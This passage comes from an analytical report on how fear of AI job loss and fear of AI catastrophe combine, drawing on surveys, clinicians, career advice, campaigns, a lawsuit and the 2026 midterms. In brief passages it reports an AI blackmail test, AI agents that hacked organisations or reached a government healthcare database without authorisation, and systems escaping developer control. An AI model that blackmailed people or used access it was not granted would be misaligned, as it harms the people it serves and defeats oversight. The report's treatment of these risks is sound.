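Fear of extinction could also reinforce fear of job loss by leading students to drop out of university. If a student leaves because she expects extinction, and the world is still there ten years later, she will be looking for work without a degree. Her decision will have given her a real reason to worry about employment, even if her beliefs about AI have not changed. The few published cases are too recent to show whether this happens.

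### How common are these choices?

There appears to be no survey of how many people left university or stopped saving because they feared a catastrophe. Judging by the available figures, which are mostly about jobs, people change direction much more often than they give up.

Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports an October 2025 survey of 3,801 US students. Of these, 16% had already changed their major or field of study because of AI's potential impact. But 12% said concern about AI's effect on the job market was an important reason they had enrolled at all, so fear of job loss also pushes some people into university. Gallup surveyed only enrolled students, so it missed anyone who had already left in despair. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) adds that 70% of technology students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing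 majors, compared with 54% in the humanities.

In Britain, 13% of 710 students and others early in their careers had changed their plans because of AI, up from 10% a year before, and another 34% were considering it, according to Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026). Fear that AI would replace the job they wanted was the most common reason, at 69%. None of the report's small sample of 30 employers expected AI to cause large-scale job losses within three years.

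News coverage can make these changes look more drastic than they are. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) reports that 31% of students had changed their career plans, but SurveyMonkey's figure also includes students who had only considered changing the industry they were aiming for. The same poll found that 20% of workers were considering a trade or manual job because of AI, though most of them thought about it only "sometimes".

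| Source | Group | Choice made because of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US students | Changed major or field | 16% |
| Gallup | US students | Enrolled partly from concern about AI and jobs | 12% |
| Times Higher Education | UK students and early-career workers | Changed career plans | 13% |
| SurveyMonkey | Workers | Changed target industry | 10% |
| SurveyMonkey | Workers | Now moving to a trade or manual job | 3% |
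| Prior | US parents | Reduced college savings | 15% |

The parents in the last row doubted that a degree would be worth its cost in an economy shaped by AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, encouraged that doubt when he answered "Probably not" to a mother who asked whether she should save for college for her four- and five-year-olds.

Almost all of these choices make sense only for people who expect to have a future. A student who switches from accounting to nursing thinks AI will take some jobs and leave others. Someone convinced that everyone will die in 2030 gains nothing by changing majors, unless she would enjoy the new one more. The surveys therefore provide evidence that fear of job loss changes people's plans, but very little evidence about existential dread.

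Dropout rates do not suggest a wave of despair either. Videos of first-year students leaving college spread widely on TikTok in 2026, but *Is College Dropout TikTok Telling the Truth About Gen Z?* (Wise, 2026) reports that Gen Z is not dropping out more than earlier generations did. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) reports that 84% of Dartmouth College students who answered a survey between June and September thought AI was changing the jobs in their chosen field rather than eliminating them. Dartmouth students have unusually good prospects, so others may be gloomier. Americans in general do think less of college than they used to, and *Record-Low 31% Say College Education Is 'Very Important'* (Brenan, 2026) gives the latest Gallup figure, but high fees could explain much of the decline.

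### Effects on people already at work

The same reasoning applies to a job someone already has. *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard economic model to show how. A worker receives a wage w, and the burden of her effort is e. Each year the job has a chance λ of ending, which combines an ordinary risk with the risk that AI replaces her. If losing the job would leave her with nothing, it is worth (w − e)/(r + λ) to her, where r is the interest rate.

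Suppose that w − e is $30,000, r is 3% and the ordinary risk is 10%. The job is then worth about $231,000. A further 4% risk from AI reduces that to about $176,000. She now has less to lose if her employer catches her slacking, so the model predicts that she will work less hard unless the employer pays her more, and that she will be keener to look for another job.

Yamada and colleagues, led from Keio University in Tokyo, tested these predictions on 9,117 employed people in Japan who had used AI. The survey ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and asked how anxious people were that AI might replace them. Simply comparing anxious and calm workers could mislead, because a pessimist may both fear AI and dislike her job. The researchers therefore used an index from the International Labour Organization that scores how much of each occupation generative AI could do. A worker's pessimism does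 not affect that score, so they used it to isolate the part of workers' anxiety that comes from the job itself.

In the main analysis, people with more of this anxiety were less engaged in their work, found it less meaningful and were more likely to want to quit. The anxiety had no clear effect on "quiet quitting", which means doing only the minimum. In a simpler statistical model, the effect on quiet quitting was clear, but the effect on wanting to quit was not. The findings on engagement and meaning are more reliable because they held up in both models.

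The method works only if the AI score affects motivation solely through anxiety. This assumption may not hold, because clerical jobs score high and many people may have found them dull long before ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted for education and type of employment, but they could not fully separate the effect of AI anxiety from other differences between occupations.

Anxiety increased the wish to quit among workers aged 35 or under and those near retirement, but reduced it among those aged 36 to 55. Yamada and colleagues suggest that middle-aged workers stay because their seniority protects them and because another employer might be just as exposed to AI. A student faces the same problem when automation threatens the alternatives to a degree.

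The survey had no questions about catastrophe, and fear of catastrophe should have a different effect. A worker who thinks AI will replace her can look for a safer job, but changing jobs would not protect her from human extinction. She might lose interest in her work without seeing a reason to leave it. If lower engagement also made her easier to replace, her fear of losing her job would make that loss more likely.

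### Advice from people who take short timelines seriously

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published a book on careers in 2026. In a May interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, he said that some of the forecasters with the best records gave AI a 10% chance of automating AI research that year, and he cited an estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark of 60% by the end of 2028. Todd describes three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts decades. He thinks people should choose which one to plan for based partly on what they could contribute in each, rather than all planning for the shortest timeline. A senior government official could affect AI policy this year, while a new graduate has much less influence now and may achieve more by building skills for the longer scenarios.

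The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview with Todd, focuses on when a person's own impact will peak rather than when AGI will arrive. Judging a career by the good it does can reverse the effect of catastrophe fear, because a high risk makes a law degree a worse investment but makes work on preventing catastrophe more valuable. Todd says people can move into such work within a couple of months, often in operations, communications or policy, so it doesn't require the long training that makes other careers look pointless.

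Todd's advice on ordinary careers is fairly conventional. He sees little sense in telling a student who could become a consultant to become a plumber, because the pay gap is still wide. Suppose consultants earn $100,000 and plumbers $65,000. If consultants' pay fell by 3% a year and plumbers' rose by 2%, plumbers would take almost nine years to catch up. Todd would steer this student towards white-collar work that is messy or depends on social skills. He thinks AI strengthens the case for a trade for someone undecided between that and college, at least until robots improve. SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) describes his broader advice to keep moving to whatever AI cannot yet do.

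Ord cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he told Wiblin that it is a mistake to treat any one date as certain. He rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He would prefer different people to specialise in different timelines, so somebody is prepared whenever transformative AI arrives.

Ord also suggests that even a superintelligence might at first resemble a brilliant graduate with no experience of any particular workplace. He thinks it could need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. That would reassure a 50-year-old manager much more than it would a student, who would be competing with it for entry-level work.

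Even on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people take AI catastrophe seriously, one reply in *How do I plan my life* strongly discourages almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out of college. The writer suspects a degree may become a more useful signal as AI improves, because work tests will reveal less about applicants' own ability.

### Advice from people who reject them

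Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, disputes that timelines are short. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are unable to build superintelligence, and that it would take many more technical breakthroughs if it is possible at all. A student who agrees with him can leave the risk of catastrophe out of her career planning, but she should still consider the risk of automation, because much weaker AI could take over her intended job.

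Marcus is also sceptical of timelines of two to three years, but in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he warns that even 10 to 20 years is not a lot of time to make AI safe. That might or might not be enough time for the degree in the example to pay off. The extra pay would be worth only $72,000 if it stopped after year 10, but $167,000 if it lasted until year 20.

Mainstream career advisers mostly don't discuss AGI dates. The experts Stillman cites tell students to worry less about their major and more about creativity, taste and critical thinking. Chris Rea, a British careers specialist, told Times Higher Education that universities should help "strip all that rhetoric away" when students hear talk of a job-market "doomsday". His advice could calm a student who has misread the hiring figures, but it doesn't address the fear of one who left university because she expected to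 die.

Todd and the mainstream advisers would probably give most students much the same advice about an ordinary four-year degree. Timelines matter more for careers with long training, such as medicine. If extra pay starts in year 12 instead of year 5 and lasts just as long, it loses about 19% of its value with no risk from AI and about half under the example's two risks. But AI may take longer to replace a surgeon than an accountant.

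## How do the two fears combine in one person's distress?

A student who leaves university because she expects AGI soon may have weighed her options, or she may feel that there is no future to study for. Surveys and experiments mostly record what people believe, so evidence about how the two fears feel together comes from clinicians, a few questionnaires and what people write online. None of this evidence tracks individuals closely enough to show one fear turning into the other.

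### What clinicians describe

In February 2026, Blashki wrote about a patient who was half smiling but clearly unsettled by AI. He links this unease to a sense that the systems people live in are changing quickly and that nobody has consulted them. He adds that some people worry less about being replaced than about being diminished. Fear of an AI apocalypse tends to surface in response to news, as when strange conversations appeared on Moltbook, a site marketed as a social network for AI agents.

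Other clinicians mostly describe doubts about self-worth. Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness* reports that Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, keeps hearing people ask where they fit now. In Axios' *AI job anxiety*, the Stanford psychiatrist David Burns blames "achievement addiction", the mistaken belief that people are what they do. Coleman's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026) reports that by October, more people were bringing worries about AI to therapy.

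These accounts don't include patient counts, so they can't show how often the two fears occur together. They also show how easily dread about work can sound like dread about extinction. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Lederman (2026) describes fits of dread that have struck him about once a week since ChatGPT's release. He freezes at the prospect that everyone will lose their job.

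### Having no control

One proposed link between the two fears is a shared sense of powerlessness. Suppose a bookkeeper learns that her firm has bought an AI system to do her accounts. She had no say in the decision and can't stop it. That evening she reads that AI companies are racing to build superintelligence, and she has no say in that either. The second story feels like a larger version of the first, so it frightens her more than it would have before she learned about the purchase.

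In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, the psychiatrist Jo (2026) divides AI anxiety into five kinds, including fears of job loss, loss of control and catastrophe. Jo suggests that these kinds can strengthen each other, and that distrust of AI systems can grow into anxiety about human survival. This is a clinical proposal based on a reading of the literature, though much research links anxiety in general to a low sense of control.

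Some data exist on the work-related part of this route. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* examined employees who felt that algorithms were managing them, and linked their frustrated need for autonomy to fear of replacement by AI and to worse health. This kind of analysis checks whether the data fit a proposed chain of causes, but the same data could also fit a different order.

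No study seems to have tested whether powerlessness at work spreads to fear of catastrophe. *Nurses' AI training acceptance and tool usage* offers weak evidence that it may not. Nurses who had trained in AI were less anxious about their jobs than other nurses, but no less anxious on a group of questions that includes AI getting out of control. Feeling able to handle a tool at work may do little to reassure someone about what AI companies are building. However, nurses who used AI tools were less anxious on every group of questions.

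Even if powerlessness connects the two fears, it might be a common cause. A woman who has felt powerless all her life could fear both losing her job and an AI catastrophe for that reason. The fears reinforce each other only if worrying about her job makes her feel more powerless, and that feeling then increases her existential dread.

### Losing a purpose

A second route runs from work to meaning:

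1. A person's work gives her an identity and a reason to think she matters.
2. AI threatens to do the work better, so she doubts that anyone needs her.
3. She starts to wonder what people in general are for, if AI can do everything better.
4. Humanity's future comes to look bleak to her, and warnings of catastrophe fit that picture.

The second step has the most support. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* theorizes that work seems significant to people partly because it expresses their identity, so it loses some of its point when AI makes their occupation seem less special. In Yamada and colleagues' survey, Japanese workers who were anxious about replacement did find their work less meaningful. *Psychological impacts of AI-induced job displacement among Indian IT professionals* found identity crises, rumination and social withdrawal among people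 who had lost their jobs.

The only evidence for the third step is personal and clinical accounts, such as Ryan's. The fourth step seems to have no data behind it, and its reasoning has a gap, because "What are people for?" is a different question from "Will people survive?" If AI did all the work and everyone lived in safety and comfort, people would have more reason than ever to ask the first question but little reason to ask the second.

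The fears could also make each other harder to bear without making either seem more likely. McNamara and Thornton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, advise therapists to help patients find an identity outside work, for example as a parent, mentor or volunteer. Thinking of himself as a father might comfort a man who fears only for his job, but it may not help if he also expects a catastrophe and fears for his children. Similarly, someone frightened of extinction might normally distract herself with work, which is harder if she expects AI to take her job. No study has tested this, but it would explain how two moderate fears could add up to severe distress.

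### Reading about both

The third route is the news. Jo describes people who repeatedly search for information about AI to calm themselves, find catastrophic or sensational stories, and become more anxious. An accountant worried about losing her job might start by looking for news about accounting jobs. If three of the ten articles she reads each week mention extinction, and her worry leads her to read twenty, she will see about six that do, even though the danger hasn't changed.

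Many articles carry both warnings, including the one with Amodei's May 2025 interview. Anyone who read it out of concern for their career also learned about the blackmail test.

This route has some experimental support. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment slightly raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, but participants read them only once. The idea that worry and searching increase each other rests on clinical opinion. Reading could also reduce the accountant's worry if she finds out that her firm is still hiring.

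### Yalom's four concerns

In *The texture of AI dread* (June 2026), an essayist who writes as michaellwy argues that anxiety about AI is "materially triggered and existentially experienced". The worry starts with money, since people fear for their wages and expect a few companies to take the gains. But conversations soon move from whether people will have jobs to what humans will be for, and he thinks economics can't explain that part of the anxiety.

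To explain it, he turns to the psychiatrist Irvin Yalom. In his 1980 book *Existential Psychotherapy*, Yalom traced much human distress to four concerns that come with being alive: death, freedom, isolation and meaninglessness. Having these concerns isn't an illness. On this view, people normally cope with them through institutions, traditions, beliefs and habits.

A job is plausibly one of those supports, which would explain why losing it can expose concerns that have little to do with pay. But the four concerns connect the two fears less neatly than they first seem to:

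| Concern | How losing work could raise it | How expecting catastrophe could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Retirement or redundancy can make life seem nearly over | Everyone might die |
| Freedom | Nobody tells her what to do with her day, so she must decide | People might lose the power to decide anything |
| Isolation | She loses her colleagues | Her friends think she is being absurd |
| Meaninglessness | Nobody needs her skills | Nobody will be left to benefit from what she does |

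Yalom used "freedom" to mean the burden of having to shape one's own life. Losing a job can increase that burden, but losing control to AI is closer to the opposite problem. Fear of an AI catastrophe is far more directly about death than fear of job loss is. The two fears overlap most clearly in meaninglessness, because both dangers can make effort seem pointless.

The framework is also so broad that it fits almost any misfortune. Divorce can raise all four concerns, but that doesn't mean divorce and AI reinforce each other. One of michaellwy's examples supports a simpler explanation, that the fear is about money and status. He mentions software engineers in San Francisco who earn $500,000 a year and see themselves as future members of a "permanent underclass".

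If the dread were mainly existential, a guaranteed income would not relieve most of it. The dread may be mainly existential for the workers in Jacobs's survey who would turn down a guaranteed income to keep their jobs. For many of the others, a secure income might relieve much of the worry.

### Attempts to measure existential anxiety

*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 adults in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. It reported that 96% feared death in connection with AI, 93% were anxious about meaninglessness and 88% felt guilt over potential AI catastrophes.

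These figures are not credible measures of fear of AI. The researchers took a general questionnaire about existential anxiety and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each of its 13 statements. One statement was "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." None mentioned an AI catastrophe. Nearly half of the participants said they had never heard of tools such as ChatGPT, so they were probably answering about death in general.

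The scoring also inflates the results. The 96% must include everyone who gave an anxious answer to either of the two statements about death, because neither statement alone drew that many anxious answers. Only about 56% gave anxious answers to both. At least 29% agreed both that thinking about death made them anxious and that they were not anxious about it.

Even more strangely, 82% answered "no" to "I know life has meaning". If someone accidentally swapped yes and no when coding the answers, the true results would be much more ordinary, with 82% knowing that life has meaning and 10% often anxious about death. The article doesn't establish that this happened, but the published numbers are a poor basis for any claim about AI. The sample came from social media and excluded people with a history of mental illness, which makes the high anxiety even more surprising.

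In a German study, *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) gave the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale to 3,270 adults in January 2025. People with more AI anxiety tended to have more symptoms of general anxiety (a correlation of 0.34) and depression (0.32), and somewhat less sense of purpose in life (−0.21).

One group of survey items covers jobs, dependence on AI and laziness, and another covers misuse of AI, AI getting out of control and robots becoming independent. Scores on the two groups correlated at 0.86, about twice the correlation Uğur and Dursun found for job replacement and an AI revolt. But every item in both groups begins with "I am afraid", and neither group measures just one fear, so 0.86 probably exaggerates the connection between the two fears.

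The study helps test one rival explanation, that generally anxious people fear everything. If general anxiety were the only link between the two groups of questions, and correlated with each at 0.34, the two groups would correlate at only 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.12. To produce the 0.86 correlation, general anxiety would have to correlate with each at about 0.93. So current anxiety symptoms explain little of the overlap, though a general dislike of AI could still explain much of it.

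Retired people scored higher than full-time workers (75.0 against 65.9 on a scale from 21 to 147), so fear of losing their own jobs can't be the main source of their anxiety. But the total also includes fear of learning to use AI, which may be more common among older people.

### What 1,454 Reddit comments show

*Algorithmic anxiety* (2026), a study from the University of Johannesburg, analysed 1,454 comments from a single Reddit thread that asked people who had lost their jobs to AI what happened. The researchers used software to classify the comments' tone, then read them for recurring themes.

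VADER, a program that looks up words in a list, classed 52% of the comments as positive, while a language model that uses context classed 51% as negative and only 12% as positive. The researchers trust the language model more, because VADER scored jokes such as "Great news, everyone gets to retrain for jobs that do not exist yet!" as positive. They admit that dark humour might sometimes be a sign of coping well.

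Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent, so its themes are more informative than its percentages. It reports 659 comments that VADER rated positive and the language model rated negative. If so, the two programs could have agreed on at most 28% of comments, which is about what chance would produce, yet the study reports fair agreement beyond chance.

The seven themes were betrayal by employers, loss of identity, stress from compulsory AI, devalued expertise, anxiety about the future, cynical adaptation, and the lasting value of human contact. People were angrier at executives than at the technology. A teenager who had wanted to be a scientist was "losing hope" that this would be an option. A former payroll worker, now back in food service, wrote of "existential angst" about money and career.

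None of the themes is about catastrophe. The researchers write that stress about AI involves questioning "the future viability of humanity", but none of the comments they print mentions extinction. These people had lost their work or feared losing it, and their anxiety about the future was about their careers. The question invited answers about careers, as it did for the young mathematicians in the MIT survey, so the lack of comments about extinction is only weak evidence against a link between the two fears.

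The thread's title also attracted people with bad experiences, and nobody could check their stories. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often Western than workers in general.

### When does worry become an illness?

"AI anxiety" is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Jo treats it as a source of stress that can bring on or worsen anxiety, depression and obsessive symptoms in vulnerable people. Hajek and colleagues note that the anxiety scale has no cutoff score for a disorder.

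The proposal for AI replacement dysfunction began when Stephanie McNamara, a psychology student, noticed layoffs caused by AI. According to the University of Florida's *UF researchers identify mental health effects of AI-driven job insecurity* (2026), she is still looking for a project that would collect data. McNamara and Thornton offer a five-statement questionnaire, which nobody has yet validated. Each statement is scored from 0 to 4, and they suggest that a total of 10 or more may deserve a closer look.

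A translator could reach the threshold of 10 without being unwell. She would score 8 if she strongly agreed that AI would replace her profession and that her skills were becoming obsolete, both of which might be true. Moderate distress would add the other two points. Another statement is about difficulty imagining a meaningful future in one's career, and someone who expects extinction could agree with it while feeling secure at work.

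Clinicians usually ask whether a fear is out of proportion to the danger. That is hard to judge here because AI researchers disagree so much about the chance of catastrophe. A patient who puts it at 10% agrees with some experts. The fear's effect on her daily life is a better guide. Jo advises clinicians to look for lost sleep, falling performance at work or school, withdrawal from other people and suicidal thoughts. They should also check whether a belief has become fixed and unrealistic, such as a conviction that AI is secretly controlling the patient.

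Therefore, a person's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is does not by itself show whether they have a disorder or need treatment. Blashki recommends that anyone with persistent or distressing symptoms see a doctor or mental health professional.

### What might help?

Saving six months' pay or retraining as a nurse helps only with the risk of job loss, so a person who also has existential dread about AI may be puzzled that she still can't sleep.

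Researchers have tested learning about AI more directly than the other suggestions, with mixed results. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* found that students who understood AI better were less anxious about it, but this may be because calm students are readier to learn. *Artificial intelligence anxiety and its association with willingness to receive AI-related training* cites a study by Othman and colleagues in which anxiety fell after training. But in *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course*, 34 trainee teachers took a course that used AI, and their average anxiety barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.74. With so few people, the study could have missed a fall of about a third of a point.

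Therapies for AI worry come from the treatment of other kinds of distress, and Jo acknowledges that few studies have tested treatments for AI anxiety. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to question frightening thoughts. In Jo's example, a patient replaces "AI will completely replace my job" with the thought that AI may automate some tasks but human judgment will remain crucial. The new thought helps only if it is true. It would do little to comfort a translator whose clients have already left, and a therapist can't tell anyone the correct probability of extinction.

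Acceptance and commitment therapy avoids this problem because it doesn't require the forecast to be wrong. The patient learns to notice "I am having the thought that I will fail because of AI" and then asks what she can do today that matters to her. This approach may suit people with both fears better because it uses the same method for either, but that would need to be tested.

Limiting news reduces exposure to both warnings but doesn't change either risk. Jo suggests choosing a few reliable sources, setting a time limit and not searching before bed. Reading for twenty minutes on Saturday is very different from being unable to open a message from one's manager, but people can take limits too far. McNamara and Thornton count avoiding news about AI as a sign of distress in their questionnaire, and a worker who skips every article about her industry may miss a chance to retrain.

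| Suggestion | Job risk | Catastrophe risk | Evidence that it eases AI worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about AI | May fall | Unchanged | A few studies, mixed results |
| Retraining or saving | Falls, or does less damage | Unchanged | Apparently untested |
| Limiting news | Unchanged | Unchanged | Clinical opinion |
| Therapy | Unchanged | Unchanged | Borrowed from treatment of other distress |
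| Collective action | Could fall | Could fall | Borrowed mainly from climate anxiety |

Collective action is the only suggestion in the table that could reduce both risks. A union can bargain over how an employer uses AI, and voters can press for safety rules. Blashki encourages patients to ask who is responsible when AI is used and to support regulation. He has found that worries about health, the environment and technology tend to ease once they are specific and people can act on them, so his advice on AI draws partly on experience with environmental worry.

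Psychologists who study climate anxiety have often suggested that acting with others relieves helplessness. There is some reason to think this would also help with AI worry, because the two anxieties correlate about as strongly with general anxiety. Hajek and colleagues compare their correlation of 0.34 for AI anxiety with an earlier finding of 0.31 for climate anxiety. The figures for fear of COVID-19 and of war were higher, at 0.76 and 0.64. But a similar correlation doesn't mean that the same remedy works, and there appears to be no trial of collective action for AI worry.

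One person's effort to prevent a catastrophe will also barely change the risk, so any relief would have to come mostly from company and a sense of purpose. Someone might find both by joining a campaign, but she would also spend a lot of time reading about extinction.

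## What happens when campaigns join the two warnings?

People who join a campaign about AI often hear about lost jobs and extinction together. Campaigners combine the two to win support for new laws. There is some evidence that warnings about jobs increase this support, but much less evidence that they make people more afraid.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, is the best-known example. Its introduction warns first of economic obsolescence, then of lost freedom and dignity, and finally of possible extinction. The demand itself does not mention jobs. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group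 Ekō.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names signatories from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The long list of dangers may have helped bring them together, since a trade unionist and a pastor could sign for different reasons. The signatures therefore do not show how many people hold both fears.

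The ban would do more to prevent catastrophe than to protect jobs. If nobody builds a superintelligence, none can escape human control, but an employer could still replace its call-centre staff with the ordinary AI tools that the statement endorses.

The institute had linked the two dangers before. In its March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, it asked whether people should automate away all jobs and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about extinction, with no mention of work.

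### Politicians, nonprofits and a lawsuit

Politicians on the left and right have warned about both dangers. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, said in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. He has also warned that people could lose control of AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, worked with Democrats on two bills in 2025. One would require companies to report layoffs caused by AI, and the other would have the government test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

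The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, also campaigns on both warnings. According to the encyclopedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*, the group launched the website JobLoss.ai in March 2026 to count job cuts in which AI was a stated factor. By April the count had passed 127,000. That count could be too high, because employers may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or too low, because companies rarely announce the jobs they decide not to advertise.

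Steinhauser (2026), who runs the Alliance, wrote in the *Washington Times* that AI job loss was "imminent" and that AI could destroy an estimated 300 million jobs worldwide. Goldman Sachs published the same number in 2023, but as an estimate of how many full-time-equivalent jobs were exposed to automation. Many of those jobs may change without disappearing.

The campaign group Irreplaceable also wants federal policy that both lets everyone benefit economically from AI and prevents the development of superintelligence.

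Campaigners have relied on warnings of catastrophe in court. On 12 November 2026, the Alliance, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

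Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with AI agents that hacked other organisations. It then cites AI executives' own forecasts, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its share sale, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These pages do not mention jobs. The headline of the press release, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), stresses bioweapons and cyberattacks.

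Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

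Replacing workers is not on the list, probably because an employer can usually do that legally, while hacking is a crime. So a warning about jobs may help a campaign but do little for this kind of lawsuit. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the case as of 13 November.

### The 2026 midterms

Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses in the November 2026 midterm elections, along with electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Groups concerned about AI safety supplied some of the money spent on the elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused political groups. Of this, $27.9 million came from the "Tech Right", which opposes most regulation, and $44.4 million came from groups she classes as "AI Safety" or "AI Populist".

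All 11 candidates whom the populist groups targeted lost. That record may be less impressive than it sounds, because Democrats won by a wide margin and campaign groups often spend money on races they expect to win. The industry also lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centres. But people can vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills, without fearing for their jobs or for humanity.

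In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more voters cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

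These results do not separate fear for jobs from fear of catastrophe, and politicians have little reason to separate them either. The Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed "guardrails" on AI. A guardrail could be a safety test or a limit on layoffs, so the word can appeal to people with either fear.

### Which warning do people find most persuasive?

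The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risks, set out to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, a year before the midterms. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling.

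Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. People were more likely to reject messages on the other three themes, and those about existential risk did worst.

The wording of individual messages mattered too. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, was so unpopular that it lowered the whole theme's score. People chose the other mental health messages as best about as often as worst. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores.

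According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method shows which messages people prefer, but not how many people each message would persuade to act. Someone who found all four messages on the screen frightening still had to call one the least compelling. If a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10%, the jobs message would rank first, even though both worked.

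Focus groups also gave a reason to doubt that people's fear of losing their own jobs leads to political action. Participants cared a lot about jobs, but they often thought they were responsible for retraining or protecting their own position.

### Why might extinction messages fail?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations:

- **People avoid reminders of death.** According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They may therefore dismiss a warning that everyone could die.
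- **People underestimate exponential growth.** Something that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, but most people would guess far less. Forecasts of very rapid AI progress can therefore seem unrealistic.
- **People engage more with things they can relate to themselves.** Most adults have had a job or looked for one, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these effects explain how people react to warnings about AI. Nuclear war is also a difficult case for them, because they count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that showed a nuclear attack on the United States, as a success in changing public opinion. They reply that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, so nuclear war felt less abstract than an AI takeover does now. This reply supports the third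 explanation but weakens the first, because a film about nuclear war is a very strong reminder of death.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, partly to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they probably did not set out to make extinction messages look bad. But they do have an interest in finding some message that works.

### Would extinction still come last?

No repeat of the Seismic tests appears to have been published since the warnings of September 2026, so it is unknown whether the ranking still holds. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues described concern about losing control of AI as steady, at around 60% in various polls. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, although the questions differed.

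People also have more concrete examples now. The lawsuit describes an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, which a patient can relate to more easily than a hypothetical takeover. If extinction messages failed in 2025 because the danger felt remote, they should work better now.

They could still rank last, because a theme moves up only if concern about it grows faster than concern about the others, and concern about jobs has grown too. Jain's poll showed that concern about AI does not always make it a political priority, though the poll came before the September warnings.

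### Do warnings about jobs change support or fear?

A larger experiment measured how much political messages about jobs change people's views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, having registered their plan in advance. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation, while a control group read none. There were three versions:

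- The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
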